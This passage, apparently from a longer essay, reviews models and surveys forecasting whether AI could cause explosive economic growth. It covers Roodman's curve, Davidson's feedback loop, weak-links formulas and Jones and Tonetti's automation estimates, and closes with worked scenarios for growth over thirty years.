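The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. Hanson fitted the data almost as well with a sum of four exponential curves, and the same reasoning gave a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Doubling every four years is growth of 19 per cent a year, which would not count as explosive. The predicted date varies just as widely with the assumptions. In his preferred model, if industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next growth mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates from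 2067 to 2120.

Hanson's model predicted that by 2020 the world would be halfway from farming's growth rate to industry's, which implies growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year, but world output grows by about 3 per cent. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and the next doubling took 19 years.

Hanson had softened the forecast by the end of 2000. In the May version, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the later version, which Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, he wrote that it "could see" one, and in his abstract he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

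Hanson looked for a cause and suggested one close to Mokyr's, that the industrial mode might consist of specialists creating and sharing knowledge. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. However, the numbers of important discoveries and American engineers doubled every 20 and 10 years respectively, so at least one such measure was likely to match the growth of the economy.

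### Roodman's curve

Other forecasters replaced the separate modes with a single accelerating curve. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population figures and calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By the time that date passed, population growth had been slowing for decades because people were having fewer children.

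Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same kind of equation to world output since 10,000 BC:

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, modeled world output using a parameter, B, that measures how much faster a larger economy grows. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant. If B is above 0, output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46 (2^0.55). He then added random shocks, which produced a range of dates with a median of 2047.

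Roodman does not believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as take off. In one of his simulations, rapid growth used up natural resources and output fell to zero.

By a rough calculation, growth in 2019 was already only about half what the curve implied. Leaving out the random shocks and depreciation, the equation implies that growth is 1/(B·T) when T years remain before output becomes infinite. In 2019, 28 years before the median date, growth should therefore have been 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5 per cent. Starting from growth of 3 per cent instead, with the same B, puts the explosion 1/(0.55 × 0.03) ≈ 61 years away.

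Roodman himself reports the same misfit. Output was unexpectedly high during the Industrial Revolution, and growth since 1960 has fallen steadily further behind what the model predicts. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a popular essay on the same pattern, dates the end of the trend towards infinite growth to that year.

The choice of data matters too. When Roodman fitted the equation to population instead of output, the median explosion date moved to 2175. When he fitted it to income per person, the typical simulated history exploded by 6600 BC. Fitting a curve without a causal explanation gives no guidance about which series to use or when the pattern should stop.

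### One step or a steady acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel disputes that there was a long acceleration for forecasters to extrapolate. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that a single change from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well as an acceleration over thousands of years.

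The early data can't settle the question. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000–400 BC to what seems to be one speculative paragraph in an older book. DeLong's course notes, *WEEK 2* (2026), still introduce figures for the longest run of history as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who favours the acceleration view, showed in the comments how much depends on one number:

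1. On the usual estimates, the world grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700.
2. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over that time (5^(10,000/1,700)).
3. Kremer's figures show population growing only about 42-fold before AD 1, so growth seems to have accelerated.
4. But suppose the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and the world only doubled between then and 1500. The same rate would then imply about 100-fold growth in the earlier period, which is close enough to 42-fold that there may have been no acceleration.

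Christiano thinks that errors of this size are plausible and that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are therefore nearly useless for this purpose. He still prefers steady acceleration, partly because a model with separate periods has more parameters and so can more easily fit almost any data. Garfinkel also ran a regression on population data up to 1700, which gave a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for B. That range includes steady growth, but Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the data are poor.

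Roodman made two main criticisms in his reply. He said Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to output (a B of 1), whereas any B above 0 eventually produces an explosion. He also argued that nobody can say which model fits better without first specifying how large and persistent the random errors should be. Garfinkel accepted both points. Roodman in turn accepted that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes. His model, using only data up to 1700, gave about a 10 per cent chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

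Garfinkel's better arguments don't depend on ancient statistics. If more people produce more ideas and ideas determine the pace of growth, China should have led the Industrial Revolution, since it had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain. But historians usually credit it with very little technological progress in that period. Institutions can also make an enormous difference regardless of population size, as North and South Korea show.

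Garfinkel cites both Mokyr and Allen as historians describing a change in how growth worked, although they disagree about its cause. A forecaster who accepts Mokyr's account therefore has reason to doubt the smooth curve, and shouldn't count the account and the curve as independent support for fast growth. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) offers no considered view, but mentions a crude plot of doubling times against output in which the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend.

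One step change in growth would not rule out another. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Cold Takes note while at Open Philanthropy, argues that a growth explosion this century is still plausible if history consists of separate growth modes, though the case for it is somewhat weaker. Garfinkel himself thinks that two past jumps suggest better than even odds of a third at some point. He gives no deadline, so his estimate is of little use for a forecast about AI.

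### Davidson's loop

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by explaining why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) starts from the feedback between ideas and population in Kremer's model. That feedback ended in rich countries around 1880, when families began to have fewer children as they became richer. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since 1900.

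The break would explain why a simple extrapolation fails. In the data Tom Davidson uses, growth in world output first passed 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, or one-thirteenth as long. If the third had been shorter by the same factor, growth would have reached 30 per cent around 1940.

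AI could repair the loop if it could do everything that workers do. Output would then buy more AI systems instead of feeding more people, and the systems would produce more ideas. Davidson's argument has three premises:

1. Before 1880, growth accelerated because larger populations produced more ideas.
2. It stopped accelerating because output no longer produced more people, and not because ideas had become too hard to find.
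3. AI can replace people in research and production so completely that output again produces more researchers.

Garfinkel disputes the first premise. Davidson thinks the feedback was probably important, but accepts that something else also changed around the Industrial Revolution. His main evidence for the feedback is Kremer's comparison of isolated societies, whose technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the order of their early populations. With five regions, that would happen by chance once in 120 times, but the larger populations also had other advantages.

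The second premise is plausible but hard to test, because the fall in birth rates happened only once in the leading economies. Davidson tried several growth models and found that, if population had kept responding to output, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century despite diminishing returns to research. This result is better evidence of how the models behave than of what would actually have happened.

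The third premise does not depend on history, and views about it have changed most since 2021. Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 per cent and the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at more than one-third, which multiply to more than 10 per cent. After the progress of 2026, the first figure looks much too low. Raising it to 80 per cent and leaving the second at one-third gives about 27 per cent.

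The second figure now matters more. Davidson considered energy, materials, experiments and regulation as possible bottlenecks. He thought it less than 50 per cent likely that such a bottleneck would prevent 30 per cent growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined those limits in more detail. They weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

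Their first argument is that technology, machines and artificial workers would all grow with output, which is essentially Davidson's. The second needs no new ideas at all. If companies can build AI workers cheaply enough, the workforce alone could grow fast enough to raise output by 30 per cent a year. In their model this happens if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people invest. From an estimate of how much computing the human brain does, they put c at about $15,000, so s has to be at least 20 per cent, which is an ordinary rate for a rich country.

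The result is very sensitive to c. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, c is $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce. At the rate hardware was getting cheaper, that tenfold difference would disappear in about eight years. The cost of robots is a more lasting problem. Erdil and Besiroglu leave it out of c but mention that an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, people would have to invest about 83 per cent of output. The calculation is therefore much more convincing for office work than for construction or nursing.

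The third argument allows for weak links. Suppose that AI makes 90 per cent of tasks almost free and people move to the remaining 10 per cent. With a moderate degree of complementarity between tasks, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average 58 per cent a year if that took ten years, but less than 10 per cent if it took 50. The estimate of complementarity comes from studies of labour and capital in the whole economy, which may be a poor guide to individual tasks. The hundredfold gain also assumes almost unlimited AI work. If AI increased the work done on each task only tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold.

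The objections they consider include regulation, shortages of land and energy, failures to make AI do what people intend, and a preference for services from humans. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and their historical evidence is Britain's failure to stop its machines and craftsmen from leaving. That precedent is weak because Britain wanted its own manufacturers to use the machines and tried only to keep them from foreigners. Its failure shows that a technology is hard to contain, but doesn't show how hard it is for a government to restrict one at home.

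### Forecasts that borrow a delay

Economists who expect slow growth often reason that steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity, so AI will too. Nicholas Crafts drew a more hopeful lesson in a 2021 article on AI as a general-purpose technology. He emphasised that each of these technologies had affected productivity sooner than the one before. He also thought AI might reverse the long decline in research productivity by giving researchers a new method of invention.

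The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case for delay in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They separate the invention of AI methods from product development and from adoption, and argue that people and organisations change too slowly for adoption to keep up with invention. Their argument is strongest in work where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and airlines have good reasons to test a system for years before relying on it.

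A past delay is a useful guide only if its cause still exists. Offices have to reorganise their work, so some delay is likely, but it may not last 40 years because they have no close equivalent of the old factory buildings that held back electric drive.

Some forecasts of slow growth don't assume a delay based on the history of industrialization. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very fast but expects only a modest effect on total growth in the medium term. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. The weak-links argument would hold even if every firm adopted AI immediately.

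### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey on the subject, suggests that weak links and adoption divide forecasters more than AI progress does. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected forecasts for the American economy from 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public.

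The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 per cent in most official and private forecasts. The survey also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and robots can work in any home or factory. The economists' answers were:

| | All scenarios together | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
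| Average probability | – | 14% |
| GDP growth by 2050 (% a year) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Size of the economy in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |

Karger and colleagues pooled the experts' forecasts and found a median growth rate of about 4 per cent in the rapid scenario. The upper end of the economists' 80 per cent range for 2050 was 7 per cent, far below explosive growth.

These answers imply that a higher probability of rapid AI progress would raise the economists' growth forecast only slightly. If growth is 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario and 2.5 per cent overall, it must be about 2.3 per cent otherwise. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent would therefore lift the overall forecast only to about 2.9 per cent. These figures are approximate because medians do not average exactly. They fit the finding that the experts' long-run disagreement is mostly about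 how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it will arrive.

The 3.5 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the scenario. The survey counts an ability as achieved only when AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, so by 2050 firms would have had 20 years to deploy robots that could do almost any job. In Davidson's or Erdil and Besiroglu's models, growth would then be many times higher. The economists may expect regulation, energy shortages or social upheaval to prevent this, and some mentioned all three.

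But many also relied on precedent. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some cited the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and a number pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth. Someone in 1700 could have used the same kind of argument to dismiss growth of 2 per cent a year per person. The respondents with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs, the route to growth that Mokyr's theory emphasises. The survey closed months before AI began solving dozens of famous mathematical problems, so opinions may have shifted.

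### How much depends on the knowledge account

If historians showed that coal or high wages had caused the Industrial Revolution and that knowledge had mattered little, several of these forecasts would hardly change. Hanson's and Roodman's calculations use only the size of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu's second and third arguments use the cost of computing and the structure of production, and they consider their first persuasive even if it describes economic history badly. The argument from past delays would also hold, because it concerns how firms adopt existing technology.

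Davidson's argument would lose much of its historical support, although his models would still predict explosive growth from full automation. But his version of the knowledge account differs from Mokyr's. Davidson counts how many people could have ideas, whereas Mokyr asks whether those people understood why their techniques worked and could find out what others knew. Davidson's version has trouble explaining why Britain industrialized before China, which Mokyr's was partly designed to explain.

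The difference affects what a forecaster should measure. On Davidson's account, the main questions are how many AI researchers the world can run and how quickly output can pay for more. On Mokyr's, even a huge number of them might achieve little if they could not test their ideas or if companies kept the results secret. Anton Howes, who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's post, observed that the gains from any one improvement eventually run out, so growth lasts only while new improvements keep arriving. Tractors, for example, stop adding to growth once every farm has one. To accelerate growth, AI would have to speed up the arrival of improvements that firms can use, and the number of AI researchers measures that only indirectly.

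## Combining the steps into a forecast

A forecast has to combine the fast growth of knowledge with everything that grows slowly, such as skilled labour, experiments and adoption. Economists do this by dividing production into tasks and asking to what extent doing more of one task can make up for too little of another.

### The weak-links formula

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures this. If σ is 0, producers need the tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another. In between, every task is necessary but the proportions can vary. Total output is then:

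Y = (Σ α_i · Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is the output of task i and α_i is its weight. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = Σ α_i/Y_i. Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, and AI then provides unlimited output of the tasks that make up a share s of GDP. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, which leaves 1/Y = 1 − s, so total output rises to 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02).

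For other values of σ below 1, output rises to (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level:

| Share of GDP in unlimited supply | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

With σ at 0.5, raising the share of tasks automated from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output tenfold, as much as automating the first 90 per cent does.

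The right value of σ is uncertain. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3. It reports that computers earned about 4.3 per cent of American business income around 2000 and earn about 3 per cent now, despite an enormous increase in computing power. When σ is below 1, an input's share of income falls as it becomes abundant, because its price falls faster than its use grows. But computers are only one input, and the pattern may not hold for AI that does many kinds of work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.5 and notes that some estimates are above 1, in which case there would be no weak links.

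The formula also assumes that displaced workers do no other work. Erdil and Besiroglu instead move them all to the remaining tasks, which is why automating 90 per cent of tasks raises output a hundredfold in their calculation and only tenfold here. The actual increase is probably between the two, because many software engineers, for example, would struggle to become electricians.

### What automation added to past growth

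Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, wanted to know how much of past growth came from automation. In their model a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch itself therefore gains nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

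The baseline is people's improvement at given tasks plus any other source of TFP growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the calculation has four steps:

1. Official data imply that labour became 2.3 per cent more effective each year.
2. Firms automated an estimated 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, which concentrated workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this accounts for 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 points.
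3. The baseline is the difference, or about −0.1 per cent a year.
4. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year, so machines supplied about 1.3 points. Capital earned 35 per cent of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

A baseline near zero is fairly plausible. Jones and Tonetti say that a college graduate without a computer is probably only a little better at inverting matrices today than one was in 1950. The official data already count the effect of longer schooling separately.

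They then imagine that firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. TFP growth over the period would have been about 87 per cent lower. This result is compatible with Mokyr's theory, since somebody had to discover how to improve the machines and extend them to new tasks.

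The weakest input is the 1.7 per cent. No statistical agency records which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate what fraction of each task machines did in different decades. By its estimates, the automated share of private business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. The procedure was still rough in the March 2026 draft, where the printed instructions for the car industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task.

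Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate cuts the machines' advantage from 3.6 points to 0.1, so hardly any growth would depend on automation. The result is less sensitive to σ. Freezing automation removes 57 per cent of TFP growth with σ at 0.1, and more than all of it with σ at 0.5. The 87 per cent figure is best read as conditional on ChatGPT's history of automation being right.

### Two simulations of the future

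Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate an economy in which ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and higher output pays for more research. They set the returns to research at one-third, close to the estimates for the American economy.

In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern, and growth rises from 2 per cent a year in 2020 to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

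The numbers have moved between versions. The table compares Jones and Tonetti's January draft with their March draft and with the slides for a talk that Jones gave in May:

| | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical pattern: extra income by 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Historical pattern: extra income by 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer-industry pace: growth in 2040 | – | almost 10% | 13% |

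Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes a later draft that lowers σ to 0.2 and keeps the 13 per cent figure. The revisions changed the size of the gains but not the contrast between the two simulations.

The second simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, but the American economy has grown much more slowly than that. The simulation's dates make more sense as a duration, with the explosion coming about 40 years after machines throughout the economy began improving like computers.

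Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on Φ (phi), the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to research. Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1. A rough formula for it is:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / 3%

People improve by 0.5 per cent a year in both simulations. Φ is just under 1 when the automation rate is 1.7 per cent, and about 2 when it is 4 per cent. Raising the first rate to 1.9 per cent would push Φ above 1, and ChatGPT's estimates are surely not that precise. The model therefore can't predict whether growth will eventually explode if the historical pattern continues. Its prediction for the next few decades is steadier, because income for the first 75 years is almost the same whether firms eventually automate everything or leave 3 per cent of tasks to people for ever.

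Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI may well accelerate growth, but that most weak links must be removed first. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, antibiotics and a hundred-millionfold increase in desktop computing power. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could simply be the next such invention. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

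Jones also warns that weak links could make AI's harms arrive sooner than its benefits. With σ at 0.5, unlimited output of a task worth 2 per cent of GDP would raise total output by 2 per cent. If a cyberattack cut that task's output to a tenth, 1/Y would be 0.98 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, and total output would fall by 15 per cent.

### Objections to the model

Coey lists several ways the model may be too pessimistic about AI. One is that it has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task, whereas firms could aim their research at bottlenecks. Modeling this would require a separate stock of ideas for each task. Suppose two tasks each make up half of the economy, with σ at 0.5. Research that makes one task ten times as productive raises output by a factor of 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8. If the same effort could instead make both tasks 3.2 times as productive, output would rise by a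 factor of 3.2.

Firms have always had a reason to work on their bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already reflects those efforts. People have long wanted cheaper nursing and teaching, for example. To raise that rate, AI would have to make such tasks much easier to improve, not just more rewarding to improve.

Coey also proposes relieving the labour shortage that slows growth in the model by adding digital workers, whose number rises with investment in AI. Adding them changes little by itself, because the model already lets machines fully replace people at any task they can do cheaply enough. Digital workers would raise growth a great deal if they could do most of the remaining tasks, or if firms could produce them much faster than other equipment. Either would appear in the model as faster automation.

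The Bayesian Investor post takes this argument furthest, predicting robots with general human-level skill around 2030 and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It attributes almost all of its disagreement with Jones to when such robots will arrive. Once robots could do the remaining work, human labour would no longer be the weak link, though energy might be. The reasoning is sound, but 2030 looks early. Robots can already learn to make espresso and fold laundry, but Jones's examples of tasks that are hard to automate include rewiring an old building and caring for a confused patient through the night.

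A forecast that includes self-improving AI would need two stocks of ideas, one for AI and one for everything else. If the returns to AI software research were above 1, the AI stock could grow explosively while the other grew slowly. The weak-links formula would still apply to output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI work on tasks worth half of GDP would only double output, unless the better AI could also do new tasks or speed up other research.

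AI might make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. In the model, this would raise the returns to research, and Φ is proportional to those returns. Raising them from one-third to one-half would lift the exact Φ for the first simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But better scientific tools did not stop American research productivity from falling for decades.

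Finally, people and AI may do a task better together than either could alone, as the customer support agents did. In the model, people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 per cent a year, so if some tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to that rate. If AI helped people improve by 2 per cent a year, long-run growth would be 2 per cent instead.

### A combined model to 2030

Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues combine weak links with adoption and unemployment in a model published by the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. Users choose what fraction of cognitive tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much it saves on each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The paper gives three examples, without probabilities, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. In the third, AI does almost half of today's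 cognitive work, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent.

Faster research raises labour productivity by only well under 1 per cent in all three cases, because new ideas accumulate slowly and research still needs physical work. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

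### Three worked scenarios

A longer forecast needs a simpler model. The scenarios below are illustrations for a rich country that would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI, and their inputs are chosen to show how the calculation works. Output after T years, compared with today, is:

1.02^T × K × W

K is the gain from extra knowledge and W is the gain from removing weak links. The calculation uses four inputs:

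- m is the amount of new research compared with what people would have done without AI. It counts experiments as well as thinking.
- r is the returns to research.
- a is the share of the remaining tasks that AI takes over each year, in addition to the automation already included in the 2 per cent trend.
- L is the adoption lag in years. Output in year T reflects what AI had achieved by year T − L, and n stands for T − L, or for 0 if the lag is not yet over.

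If cumulative research normally grows by 5 per cent a year and σ is 0.5, the two gains are:

K = [(1 + m × (1.05^n − 1)) / 1.05^n]^r

W = 1 / (1 − a)^n

In the middle scenario m is 3, r is 0.3, a is 2 per cent and L is seven years. The thirty-year calculation goes as follows:

1. The lag leaves n = 30 − 7 = 23 years of AI's achievements in use.
2. Without AI, cumulative research would grow to 1.05^23 = 3.07 times its present level. With three times as much new research, it grows to 1 + 3 × 2.07 = 7.21 times. That is 2.35 times as much, so K = 2.35^0.3 = 1.292.
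3. People still do 0.98^23 = 63 per cent of the tasks, so W = 1.591.
4. Output is 1.292 × 1.591 = 2.06 times what it would have been. Over 30 years this adds about 2.4 per cent a year, which raises average growth to 4.5 per cent.

The same steps give the other results:

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research (m) | 2 times | 3 times | 30 times |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
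| Remaining tasks automated each year (a) | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Adoption lag (L) | 15 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Tasks automated and in use by year 10 | 0% | 6% | 52% |
| Tasks automated and in use by year 30 | 7% | 37% | 94% |
| K × W after 10 years | 1.00 × 1.00 | 1.07 × 1.06 | 2.45 × 2.09 |
| K × W after 30 years | 1.11 × 1.08 | 1.29 × 1.59 | 3.46 × 17.2 |
| Growth in years 1–10 (% a year) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 20 |
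| Growth in years 11–20 (% a year) | 2.8 | 5.4 | 16 |
| Growth in years 21–30 (% a year) | 3.1 | 4.7 | 14 |
| Average over 30 years (% a year) | 2.6 | 4.5 | 17 |

The slow scenario is close to the 2.5 per cent that the median economist expects. After ten years, output in the middle scenario is 14 per cent higher than without AI, slightly above the 11 per cent that Aghion's figures imply. Growth then peaks in the second decade because a one-time jump in research has its largest effect early.

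In the fast scenario the economy is more than 100 times its present size after 30 years, but growth exceeds 30 per cent only in years 4 and 5, and only because the scenario assumes that research rises thirtyfold at once. If displaced workers moved freely to the remaining tasks, W would be squared and growth would average 29 per cent over the 30 years. The calculation also leaves out the extra machines that a richer economy would buy, which could push growth above 30 per cent. But it probably counts some gains twice, since research is partly how firms learn to automate tasks.

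### Which input matters most

Changing one input of the middle scenario at a time, first to its slow value and then to its fast one, gives these average growth rates:

| Input changed | Growth over 10 years (%) | Growth over 30 years (%) | Historical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 4.5 | – |
| New research: 2 or 30 times | 3.0 or 7.7 | 4.1 or 6.8 | Diesel needed four years of workshop trials after he had his theory |
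| Returns to research: 0.25 or 0.40 | 3.2 or 3.6 | 4.3 or 4.8 | American TFP rose far more slowly than research effort |
| Tasks automated each year: 0.5% or 10% | 2.9 or 6.0 | 3.3 or 11.5 | Jones and Tonetti's 1.7% for private business and 4.2% for computer makers |
| Adoption lag: 15 or 3 years | 2.0 or 4.9 | 3.8 or 4.8 | Large gains came 10 to 27 years after usable versions of steam, electricity and computers |

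Over ten years, the amount of new research makes the largest difference, and a long adoption lag can cancel the gains altogether. Over thirty years, the pace of automation matters most, partly because its two values are so far apart. But it still matters most when each factor is changed by a factor of two. Doubling the automation rate raises thirty-year growth from 4.5 to 6.1 per cent. Doubling the returns to research raises it to 5.4, doubling new research to 5.1, and halving the lag to 4.8.

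Knowledge has a smaller long-run effect than automation in this calculation because knowledge has diminishing returns, while automation is assumed to remove the same fraction of the remaining weak links each year. That assumption is optimistic if the last tasks are the hardest to automate. The fast scenario's rate of 10 per cent a year is also more than twice the rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the computer industry.

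Over thirty years, the elasticity σ matters more than the adoption lag. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts growth in the middle scenario from 4.5 to 3.6 per cent. Keeping σ at 0.5 and letting displaced workers move freely raises growth to 6.1 per cent. The history of steam or electricity isn't enough to settle the value of σ or how freely workers would move, because neither technology took over most of the work in an economy within a few decades. The closest precedent is the movement of workers out of farming, which took generations in most countries.
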